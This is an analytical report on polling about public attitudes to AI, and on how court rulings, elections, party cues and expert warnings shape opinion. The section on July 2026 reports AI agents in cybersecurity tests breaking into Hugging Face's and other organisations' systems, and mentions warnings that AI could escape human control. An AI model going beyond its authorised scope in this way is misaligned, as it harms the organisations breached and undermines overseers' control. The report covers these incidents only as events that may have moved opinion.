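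Quinnipiac University asks by telephone whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, includes the second figure in a comparison of five surveys with random samples. Roser leaves out polls of people who signed themselves up for a panel, as such polls can be badly biased. That excludes YouGov, which has asked several times how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. In April 2023, 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned, and in November 2023, 43 per cent were (YouGov, 2023).

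Fox News (2026) reported in January that 63 per cent of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and said this view had been largely consistent since 2023. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked people in Britain what would make them more comfortable with AI. The share choosing laws and regulation rose from 62 per cent in the first survey, in the winter of 2022–23, to 72 per cent in late 2024.

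In the table, "flat" means sampling error could explain the change, and "drifting" means the change is probably real but too slow to count as abrupt.

| Question | Readings | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 38% (Dec 2022), 52% (Aug 2023) | Abrupt |
| The same question since then | 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) | Flat |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% (Apr 2025), 55% (Mar 2026) | Abrupt, on two readings |
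| Worried that technology will make own job obsolete (Gallup, workers) | 13% (2017), 20% (2025), 27% (Aug 2026) | Drifting |
| Own job likely to go within five years (Gallup, workers) | 15% (2025), 18% (Feb 2026) | Drifting |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years (Pew Research Center) | 64% (2024), 71% (2026) | Drifting |
| AI could get out of control and endanger humankind (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | about 62% (Aug 2025), 62% (Oct 2026) | Flat |
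| Government should not use AI to choose military targets (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | 49% (Aug 2025), 57% (Oct 2026) | Drifting |
| Lack confidence in government to regulate AI (Fox News, voters) | similar since 2023, 63% (Jan 2026) | Flat |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (Apr 2023), 43% (Nov 2023) | Flat |
| Laws would make people more comfortable with AI (Britain) | 62% (2022–23), 72% (2024) | Drifting |

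Several of these marks are provisional. The British figure rose by exactly 10 points over about two years, but there is no reading in between, so most of the rise could have happened in a few months. Gallup's seven-point rise is too small to count as an abrupt shift, but it was fast for that question, on which the figure took two years to rise by the same amount after 2021. If Gallup questioned 500 workers each time, sampling error could produce a difference of about 5 points, or 6 with a design effect of 1.5, so the rise is probably real.

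Quinnipiac's 11-point rise in pessimism is well outside sampling error, but it needs checking against a third poll, as did the 10-point rise in support for desegregating social clubs, which was exaggerated. Answers to Pew's question hardly changed between June 2025 and June 2026, possibly because Pew offers a middle answer, which 37 per cent chose in 2026. Quinnipiac doesn't offer one. Between its two polls, the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38 to 34 per cent, while the share giving neither answer fell from 18 to 11 per cent, so the second fall accounts for most of the rise in pessimism. Quinnipiac may have recorded undecided people making up their minds, while similar people in Pew's survey kept choosing the middle answer.

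### After the release of ChatGPT

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that answers questions and writes text. Within weeks, millions of people who had never knowingly used an AI system were talking to one. The release was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it caused no sudden, visible harm.

Pew's surveys show the clearest abrupt shift in any American series on AI. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37 per cent in November 2021 and 38 per cent between 12 and 18 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. By the next survey, in the first days of August 2023, it had risen to 52 per cent. Each sample had more than 10,000 people, so chance can't explain a 14-point rise in under eight months, and the three later surveys confirm that it lasted.

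Most people who became concerned had probably been ambivalent before. The share who felt equally concerned and excited fell from 46 to 36 per cent, while the share who were mainly excited fell from 15 to 10. Concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, so whatever caused the change affected both parties about equally.

A change in wording could have inflated the rise. Roser notes that Pew's 2021 question began with a definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", while later questions said "artificial intelligence (AI)". But worry also grew in responses to Gallup's question about jobs, which does not mention AI. The share of college graduates who were worried rose from 8 per cent in 2021 to 20 per cent in 2023, dpa-AFX reports. Chatbots that could draft letters and write code were a more obvious threat to graduates' work than to manual trades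 such as plumbing.

It is harder to say how much of the shift ChatGPT itself caused. Between the two Pew surveys, OpenAI released a much more capable model, GPT-4. Thousands of people, including prominent researchers, signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training more powerful systems, and in May 2023 hundreds of experts and executives signed a statement naming extinction as a risk of AI. People could have become concerned because they tried a chatbot, because they read these warnings, or because friends and colleagues were talking about both. Only the last explanation involves the imitation that threshold models describe, and two annual surveys can't distinguish it from the others.

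Because of this delay, a poll taken soon after an event may not show its effect on opinion. A forecaster who saw only the December 2022 figure would have concluded that ChatGPT had left opinion unchanged.

### After the break-ins of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents, which had been taking part in a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents were involved in the attack. On 30 July, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three other organisations during badly configured tests.

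These incidents come close to the loss of control that some researchers expected to decide public opinion, but few people outside the affected organisations would have noticed any damage.

The polls were badly timed to measure the effect. Pew finished its 2026 survey on 28 June, two weeks before the attack. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed its panel from 16 June to 19 July, so nearly all responses also came before the disclosure. Fox News (2026) found in May that 77 per cent of registered voters considered AI regulation extremely or very urgent, so any increase after July would have started from a high level.

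The best available comparison is the Reuters/Ipsos question about AI getting out of control, which is also close to what the break-ins were about. About the same share of voters agreed in August 2025 and October 2026. If both samples had about 3,500 voters, as the second did, the polls would probably have shown a lasting change of 3 points. Concern could still have risen in July and fallen back by October, as support for stricter gun laws did after Parkland.

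Gallup interviewed workers between 3 and 24 August, just after the disclosures, but the seven-point rise in fear of obsolescence was more likely a reaction to what AI could do at work, or to reports of employers using it. The rise could have happened at any time since August 2025, and the figure from Gallup's other question about job losses had already risen by February. In June, before the break-ins, Pew found that 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64 per cent in 2024. An AI system breaking into a company's servers would also be an odd reason for people to start worrying about their own jobs.

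The Annenberg panel could provide a better test of how future incidents affect opinion because it interviews the same people repeatedly. Of the 1,320 people in its summer survey, 1,241 had also taken part in February and March. Each survey has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the results of two independent surveys would have to differ by about 4.9 points to indicate a change in opinion. When the same people answer twice, much of the sampling error cancels out. If the correlation between their answers is *r*, the margin for the change is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). With a correlation of 0.6, it would be about 3.1 points. Repeated interviews also show how many people changed their minds in each direction, which can't be determined from the two totals alone.

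### After the warnings of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". It called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination within the industry and between countries on the pace of development. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the pace needed managing, and on 23 September both men briefed the United Nations Security Council. President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH. He also met technology executives at the White House, where he said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

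Several pollsters interviewed people within a month of the essay, but few had asked the same question shortly before. The Reuters/Ipsos figure for a negative effect on society rose slightly between August and September, though sampling error could explain the rise. Answers about AI endangering humankind also showed no lasting change after the warnings or the break-ins.

YouGov described the period differently. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), its report on a survey of 18–21 September, distinguishes people who consider the risks "very serious" from the rest. Both accounts can be right. Someone who agreed in 2025 that AI *could* endanger humankind, and who now thinks about it every week, gives Reuters/Ipsos the same answer as before but may give YouGov a stronger one. Agree-or-disagree questions can't detect changes in how strongly people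 feel, which may be what warnings from company leaders affect most. Experiments that vary who delivers a warning are better suited to measuring that effect.

In April 2026, before the break-ins and the warnings, Americans were roughly split over which party they trusted more to handle AI. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 9–13 October, taken after both, 26 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 19 per cent the Republicans, while 49 per cent trusted neither. The Democrats were gaining on many issues before the midterm elections, so the change may have little to do with AI.

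### How worried Americans were in autumn 2026

The remaining polls from that autumn each measure opinion at a single point, so they can't show whether it changed. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, days after Amodei's essay. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that even more worried about people using AI to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI development completely, partly because most thought the United States had to compete with China. They wanted it to slow down, and they wanted companies and the government to share responsibility for managing it.

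In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published on 8 October, 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent at about the right speed and 8 per cent too slowly. About 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. In January, a Fox News poll found that 6 in 10 registered voters thought the *use* of AI was moving too fast. The two polls asked different questions of different populations, so their similar figures do not show that opinion stayed the same in between.

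The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked 2,545 adults to rate particular risks of AI. Some 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than for any other risk listed, including the loss of many jobs (65 per cent) and of people's ability to make their own decisions (62 per cent). The break-ins had been in the news for three months and may have influenced the hacking figure, but there is no earlier reading to show by how much. Most respondents called AI bad for society, but respondents were almost evenly split on whether it was good or bad for them personally.

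Answers about AI's danger to human survival vary greatly with the wording of the question. The lowest figure in the table comes from a survey of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, a political magazine, presented in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026).

| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
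| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 (voters) | AI could get out of control and put humankind at risk | 62% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction from AI | 33% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 (voters) | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

If these results were mistaken for a trend, concern would seem to rise by 46 points between June and September and then fall by 40 points in October. The word "concerned" draws the most agreement, perhaps because people can be concerned about something they consider improbable. *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises YouGov's similar wording because it leaves unclear whether respondents should take into account how likely they think extinction is.

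### Differences by party and age

The total share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI has been flat since 2023, but the shares within each party have moved a lot in opposite directions. The table gives the share for each party, including independents who lean towards it.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | −14 |
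| 2022 | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | −13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | −9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | +1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | +7 |

Democrats are now more concerned about AI than Republicans, a reversal of their earlier positions, but the gap between the parties is smaller than it was in 2021. Since 2023, concern has risen by 10 points among Democrats and fallen by 10 among Republicans, so the two changes cancelled out in the national figure. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly changed. Even among liberal Democrats, concern rose by an average of only 6 points a year, which counts as drift under this report's working threshold.

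Control of the White House probably explains part of this. Atkinson and colleagues found that opinion on many issues cycles with the party in power, and all of the increase in Democrats' concern since 2023 came after the summer 2024 poll, the last before Trump returned to office. The timing fits Republicans less well, since their concern had already fallen by 4 points between 2023 and 2024.

The gap between liberals and conservatives in concern about AI ending humanity has clearly widened. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned. In 2026, the shares were 61 and 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Democrats have also overtaken Republicans in expecting AI to reduce jobs, but the gap between the parties has narrowed. In 2024, 70 per cent of Republicans and 58 per cent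 of Democrats told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 68 and 75 per cent in 2026. The Democrats' 17-point rise in two years is close to the threshold for an abrupt shift, but nobody can tell whether it crossed that threshold without a 2025 poll.

CBS News nevertheless concluded in September that views on AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship", and that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic in general. Much of the disagreement between polls comes from the questions they ask. In the AP-NORC poll, most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers. They differed more on its pace, as about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Questions about the government's performance on AI partly measure what people think of the president, and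 on these the gap was wider still. Among Democrats, 92 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, while 80 per cent of the Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approved.

Age differences also depend on the question. In 2017 and 2018, younger and older workers were similarly worried about obsolescence. By August 2026, worry had grown to 34 per cent among workers aged 18 to 44 but had stayed about the same, at 19 per cent, among those aged 45 and over. In the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 65 per cent of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over.

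But younger voters are less keen on regulation. In May, Fox News found that 69 per cent of voters under 30 considered it urgent, against 84 per cent of those aged 65 and over. In its January poll, the older group was also more likely than the younger to say that AI use was moving too fast. In October's AP-NORC poll, however, people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 or over. Young people's views may have changed sharply during 2026, but the difference could equally reflect who took part, because Fox News interviewed registered voters, mostly by telephone, and many people under 30 are not registered.

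### How much AI matters to people

In the Argument poll of 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. Jain calculates that 25 per cent of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. If the two answers were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 1.6 per cent (27 per cent of 6 per cent). Voters who thought extinction likely were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to name AI as a top issue. About two-thirds of the voters who named AI did not think extinction likely and presumably had other reasons, such as jobs.

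Long-running measures of salience are not much help for tracking concern about AI. Gallup sorts answers about AI to its "most important problem" question into a wider category for computers and technology, which 1 per cent of Americans or fewer usually named in the years up to 2025. When Pew asked 5,103 adults in April 2026 which issues were very big problems for the country, economic issues dominated the ranking (Shepard, 2026, *Americans See Health Care Costs, Inflation as Big Problems Facing the Nation*). In YouGov's April 2023 survey, at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more Americans than AI did.

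Trippenbach and colleagues argue that expert warnings have done little to change this. They examined internet searches around the 2023 open letter, the statement on extinction and the international AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain later that year. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news reports linked chatbots to suicides, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine. The researchers also tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

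Their explanation is that people respond to dangers they can picture happening to themselves or their families, and avoid messages that remind them of their own mortality. This fits the Argument poll well, but the search data are weaker evidence than they look. Services that publish search trends usually scale each series to its highest point, so a large spike in 2025 makes earlier values look close to zero. People can also follow a story in the news without searching for a specialist phrase like "AI regulation". And Pew's measure of concern rose by 14 points during the months of 2023 when the letter and the statement appeared. If the warnings contributed to that rise, they changed personal attitudes without increasing interest in policy.

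The paper appeared in November 2025, so it does not cover the warnings that the heads of the leading AI companies gave in September 2026, during an election campaign. AI was more prominent by then. The Associated Press described data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, as having a prominent role in major races. In the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 66 per cent of adults opposed building more of them in the United States, and 72 per cent opposed one in their own community, as did 58 per cent of Republicans. A nearby data centre is the kind of concrete, local concern that Trippenbach and colleagues expected to mobilise people, but opposition to one may have more to do with electricity bills or noise than with frontier AI.

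AI was prominent in the campaign, but it did not become a standard election issue for pollsters. On 9–15 November, after the Democrats had won control of Congress, Pew asked 10,247 adults whether Trump or the Democratic leaders in Congress would have the better approach to six issues: the economy, immigration, the conflict with Iran, trade, ethics in government and healthcare (Shepard, Daniller and Van Green 2026, *In Wake of Democrats' Midterm Victory*). Pew's researchers left AI out because of their own judgement about which issues mattered most, so its absence is only indirect evidence of what voters cared about.

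## How people react to signals from institutions

An institutional signal is a decision or statement by a body or person with recognised authority, such as a court, a government or a company's leadership. Some signals, such as rulings, laws and election results, are binding. They change what people may do or who governs them, whether or not people agree. Others, such as open letters and presidents' speeches, are not binding.

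Both kinds of signal can influence opinion in two ways. People may take them as evidence of what most others accept, which changes perceived norms. Or they may learn from them what their own side believes and adopt that position, because they trust their side's leaders to know more about the subject. Political scientists call a party leader's known position on an issue a party cue.

These two processes should look different in surveys. If people learn from a ruling what others accept, supporters of all parties should revise their guesses about public opinion in the same direction, and their own confidential answers need not change. If people follow party cues, their confidential answers should change, and supporters of opposing parties should move apart whenever their leaders disagree.

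### The marriage ruling of 2015

On 26 June 2015, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that same-sex couples could marry anywhere in the country. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (Tankard and Paluck, 2017) examined whether the ruling changed perceived norms, personal attitudes or both.

Researchers began with an experiment before the Supreme Court ruled on same-sex marriage. It involved more than 1,600 people, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Some read that the Court would very probably rule in favour of same-sex marriage, and others that this was very unlikely. The Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* reports that people who expected a favourable ruling thought same-sex marriage had more public support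 and supported it more themselves.

The second study surveyed 1,063 other people five times over about five months, before and after the real ruling. Perceived support rose immediately after the ruling, but personal attitudes did not reliably change. The same pattern appeared among liberals and conservatives, according to *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, an account from Paluck's research group in Behavioral Scientist. It also describes the jump in perceived support as twice the increase in personal support over the previous 15 years. That comparison presumably uses a different scale from Pew's polls, where personal support rose by about 20 points between 2001 and 2015, since the average guess can hardly have jumped by 40 points.

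Attitudes may have moved only in the experiment because it drew a larger contrast, between people expecting a favourable ruling and people expecting an unfavourable one. The second study compared opinion after the ruling with opinion in the weeks before, when many Americans already expected the outcome. Its participants may also have tried to stay consistent, because they answered the same questions five times.

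The second study had no comparison group, because the whole country heard about the ruling at once. Perceived norms may have changed because people trusted the Court to know which way opinion was moving, as Behavioral Scientist suggests. They could instead have changed because the White House was lit in rainbow colours that evening and millions of Facebook users put the same colours over their profile pictures.

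### When laws change attitudes

State laws seem to have affected personal attitudes over a longer period. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes a 2019 study by Eugene Ofosu, Eric Hehman and colleagues. The study used about a million responses collected over 12 years by Project Implicit, a website where visitors can test their own biases. The site asks visitors how they feel about gay people and measures how quickly they associate gay people with pleasant or unpleasant words. Anti-gay bias was stable or already falling before states legalised same-sex marriage, and afterwards it fell about twice as fast. In the 15 states that had not legalised it by June 2015, bias rose just after the Supreme Court's ruling.

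The faster fall is compatible with Tankard and Paluck's finding that attitudes stayed flat. Support for same-sex marriage had been rising by about 1.4 points a year in Pew's polls. Doubling that rate would add only 0.6 of a point in five months, too little to detect in a panel of 1,063 people. Even the doubled rate would be far too slow to count as an abrupt shift.

Hehman acknowledges that laws and attitudes may each have affected the other, since states where attitudes were changing quickly were also more likely to change the law. Visitors to Project Implicit are volunteers, and the kind of person who visits can change when same-sex marriage is in the news.

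The results are weak evidence that people accept a change their own state has made and resent one imposed from outside. Courts, many of them federal, had legalised same-sex marriage in most of the states that acted before 2015, often against the wishes of state politicians. The 15 remaining states were also more conservative on average, so bias might have risen there regardless of who made the decision.

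Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* cites research that found the same acceleration after legalisation in Europe. But *Homonegative attitudes after Obergefell v. Hodges* (Turnbull-Dugarte, 2020) found that attitudes towards homosexuality in Israel became more negative after news of the American ruling, which had no legal force there. Turnbull-Dugarte calls this an anticipatory backlash. *Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage*, a research review, reports that public support for gay rights has generally been higher where same-sex marriage is legal. A forecaster could therefore expect acceptance to grow after a law of this kind, but should allow for a backlash among people who strongly oppose it.

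### What an election result reveals

An election is a binding decision, and because ballots are secret, it also shows how many people hold a view. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) tested whether learning the result makes people more willing to act on their views in public.

In 2018, researchers recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. A random half read that Hillary Clinton had won the area's central county in 2016, and the rest read that Donald Trump had won the wider metropolitan area. Both statements were true. The researchers then offered each participant an extra dollar for authorising a donation to an organisation that campaigns to reduce immigration. The donation cost participants nothing.

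Half of each group learned that a website would show the results only as percentages. The others learned that it would show their individual decisions to other participants from the area, with hints that their names might appear. The table shows how many authorised the donation.

| What participants read | Decision private | Decision public |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won the county | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won the metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

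Reading about Trump's victory made no difference to whether people donated in private, so it had apparently not changed anyone's view of immigration. But it made people 13 percentage points more likely to donate in public. Those who had read about it also estimated local agreement with anti-immigration views at 50.1 per cent on average, compared with 42.6 per cent in the other group.

Bursztyn and colleagues explain this with a model in which people want to act on their own view but also want their audience to approve of them. Let *V* be the satisfaction of acting on one's own view, *h* how much one cares about approval, and *P* the share of the audience one expects to agree. If the audience takes people's actions at face value, someone will act on their view in public when

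*V* ≥ *h*(1 − 2*P*).

The right-hand side is the social pressure to hide the view. It falls to zero when *P* reaches a half, which was about the average guess among people who had read about Trump's victory. Rearranging the formula gives a threshold for *P* of 0.5 − 0.5*V*/*h*. Andreoni and colleagues' formula gives the same threshold for someone who thinks their own switch makes no difference, if *V* is the benefit and *h* is the penalty.

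In Andreoni's laboratory societies, people saw how many others had switched, so each switch could lead to another. Here *P* is a belief about what others privately think, and one piece of news can change it for everybody at once. What people say in public can therefore change suddenly without a cascade, even though nobody's own opinion has changed.

In a second experiment, 1,830 Democrats each divided two dollars between themselves and someone who had donated to the same organisation. Participants gave more if the person had donated publicly in an area they believed Trump had won. Bursztyn and colleagues interpret the larger gift as a weaker punishment, because the donor might have been trying to fit in. If so, an election result can lead people to punish others less for expressing an unpopular view, even if they still reject that view themselves.

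The evidence on beliefs is weaker than the evidence on donations because participants guessed how common anti-immigration views were after deciding whether to donate, and some may have given higher guesses to justify their choice. The Pittsburgh results also can't show whether Trump's victory encouraged donors or Clinton's discouraged them. An earlier online experiment, run in the weeks before and after the 2016 election, suggests that Trump's victory encouraged them. Before he won, people were less willing to donate when someone could see them, and that reluctance disappeared afterward.

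Applying this to AI would require an election result that showed what people thought about AI. Midterm elections for Congress can't show how many voters want stricter rules for AI companies, because people vote for many reasons. A referendum on an AI law would be much more informative.

### Party cues

Political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* gives an influential account of how leaders shape opinion. He argues that most people pick up arguments from politicians and the media and answer pollsters based on whatever comes to mind, rather than from fixed opinions. People who follow politics closely hear more of these arguments, but they are also better at recognizing and rejecting those from the other side.

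The share of people who change their minds is the chance of hearing a message multiplied by the chance of accepting it once heard. Suppose people who pay little attention have a 20 per cent chance of hearing a message from the opposing party and an 80 per cent chance of accepting it if they do. Then 16 per cent of them change their minds. If the chances are 50 and 60 per cent for moderately attentive people, 30 per cent of them change their minds, and if they are 90 and 10 per cent for the most attentive, 9 per cent do. Moderately attentive people are the most likely to change their minds because they often hear the message but don't always recognise it as partisan.

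Zaller's theory predicts that when party leaders agree, attentive people in both parties move towards the shared position, and that when leaders disagree, attentive supporters of the two parties move apart. Zaller found both patterns during the Vietnam War. In the mid-1960s, when most leaders backed the war, attentive liberals supported it more than inattentive ones did. By 1970, after prominent liberals had turned against it, attentive liberals opposed it most.

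Experiments confirm that party cues can change what people say in confidence. In 2017, the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope ran an experiment using issues on which Trump had supported both liberal and conservative positions. They told some respondents that he favoured the liberal position and others that he favoured the conservative one. On average, Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told he held.

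The marriage study seems to contradict this account. Most Republican presidential candidates criticised the 2015 ruling and most leading Democrats welcomed it, so liberals and conservatives should have moved apart. But Tankard and Paluck found no reliable change in personal attitudes. The most likely explanation is that people learned something new from the ruling about where the country stood but not about their own side, because the parties had been arguing about same-sex marriage for more than a decade.

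Many people are still learning their party's position on AI, so party cues should affect attitudes to AI more than they affected attitudes to same-sex marriage in 2015, at least while the parties' positions are new. But national figures can hide this effect, because opposite shifts in the two parties cancel out, as they have in Pew's surveys since 2023.

### The extinction statement of 2023

The best-known signals about frontier AI have been statements. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent researchers and the heads of leading AI companies signed it.

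Three days later, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) began a two-day online poll of American adults. After weighting 2,407 responses to match the population, it estimated that 59 per cent agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 26 per cent, but half the population put the chance at or below about 15 per cent, and the most common answer was around 1 per cent.

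These figures describe what people thought of the statement when a pollster showed it to them. They can't show that it changed anyone's mind, because many people may have already agreed with it. To find out, the pollster would have had to show the statement to some people with its signatories' names and to others without them.

Disagreement with the statement isn't a good measure of confidence in AI either. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the reasons people gave and found that only 23.4 per cent of those who disagreed rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Many others thought that different threats were more urgent, which someone worried about AI could also think.

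A question about everyday worry gives a better before-and-after comparison, because Rethink Priorities had also asked it in mid-April 2023. The share who worried about AI "only a little bit" or less fell from 71 to 68 per cent. With about 2,400 people in each poll, sampling error alone could produce a difference of 2.6 points, or 3.2 with a design effect of 1.5. So any effect on worry in the first few days was small. The poll was too early to detect a slower effect, and Pew's annual surveys can't separate a slower effect from the effects of other events in 2023.

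Trippenbach and colleagues suggest why such statements may have little direct effect. They cite election studies from the 1940s which found that voters were influenced mainly by politically engaged people in their communities. If expert warnings reach most people this way, their effects would be delayed, and polls taken within days of a warning would understate them.

### Amodei's essay and the White House accord

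In September 2026, several conflicting institutional signals about AI appeared within weeks. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and warned that AI systems could escape human control. Four days later, Dario Amodei called on the industry to pace frontier AI development. Social Europe (2026) describes the unusual alignment that followed. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing AI companies, supported stronger safeguards. Trump rejected new restrictions because he thought they would benefit China, while Chinese officials saw Amodei's proposal as an attempt to contain their country's AI industry.

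On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it is closer to a statement than a binding decision.

Polls around these events measured personal attitudes, and the few questions asked both before and after them showed no clear jump. After the marriage ruling, however, perceived norms changed rather than personal attitudes. The polls would have missed a similar effect on AI, because none appears to have asked, both before and after an event, how worried people thought *others* were.

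Amodei's essay is more likely to have changed what people say inside AI companies than what the public thinks. Employees who worry about their own product have much less reason to keep quiet once the chief executive has voiced similar concerns. This is an inference from Bursztyn and colleagues, because nobody has published a count of how many employees spoke out before and after the essay. Coxon, for one, spoke out before it appeared.

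Some people may also have found Amodei persuasive because slowing down could cost his company money. Others may have suspected that the rules he wanted would hurt competitors more than his own company. A poll taken after the essay can't distinguish trust in the speaker from agreement with the argument. To separate the two, an experiment could give the same text to randomly assigned groups, attribute it to a different speaker in each, and compare their reactions.

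As party leader, Trump gave Republicans a clear cue when he called warnings about AI a hoax. Zaller's theory predicts that attentive Republicans would become less worried, while attentive Democrats would ignore him or become more worried. Democrats and Republicans now differ in this way, but Pew had already found the difference in June. A better test would compare Republicans who followed the news in September with those who didn't.

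Republicans also received conflicting cues from their own side. Social Europe notes that Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon had called for restrictions on AI and that Republicans in Texas had opposed data centres. Trump signed the accord on safeguards within weeks of dismissing the warnings. If that continues, opinion should divide less neatly by party than on older issues.

The accord could have reduced public concern by suggesting that companies had the problem under control, or increased it by confirming that there was a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people on lower incomes are both more worried about AI and less trusting of institutions, so official reassurance may work least well on the people who are most worried.

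Future polls can be compared with a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries, presented by Social Europe and completed well before September 2026. A majority in every country supported an independent authority to regulate generative AI, from about 60 per cent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 per cent in the United Kingdom. Of the personal characteristics the researchers examined, ideology best predicted people's views, and those on the left generally preferred stricter rules. The survey took place before AI executives and the president publicly disagreed, so a wider gap between left and right in a repeat survey would be some evidence that the disagreement affected opinion.

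### An experiment on politicising AI

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested what happens when politicians talk about AI in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. A randomly selected group of 3,304 read no statement. The others each read one of three statements about automation and AI by a fictitious politician. The optimistic statement promised growth and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two.

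Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and why, and whether they would sign one of three matching petitions on Change.org. Of those who had read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
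|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | no significant effect |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI changes which policies people want but makes them less willing to act, and that this helps explain why politicians have avoided the subject. The pessimistic statement was an exception, because it increased demand for intervention more than the other statements did and had no significant effect on willingness to sign. These results give a politician who wants to campaign against job losses from AI little reason not to.

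The design may also have exaggerated the demobilising effect. People who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, and some needed several attempts. The comparison group read nothing, so tiredness or irritation could explain part of the 3-point fall. If so, the pessimistic statement may have increased people's willingness to sign, offsetting the effect of tiredness or irritation. A comparison group that read a statement of equal length on another subject would settle this.

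Saying one would sign a petition is also a poor guide to actually signing it. Across the whole sample, almost 43 per cent said they would sign, but only about 3 per cent did so when the survey gave them a link at the end. The researchers could not match these signatures to the statements people had read, so they don't know whether any statement affected actual signing.

Perceived norms seem to have influenced which petition people chose. In a follow-up survey, participants expected the balanced and pessimistic petitions to attract far more signatures than the optimistic one, even if they had chosen the optimistic one themselves. The researchers believe this expectation explains why an optimistic statement did not make optimists more likely to sign the optimistic petition.

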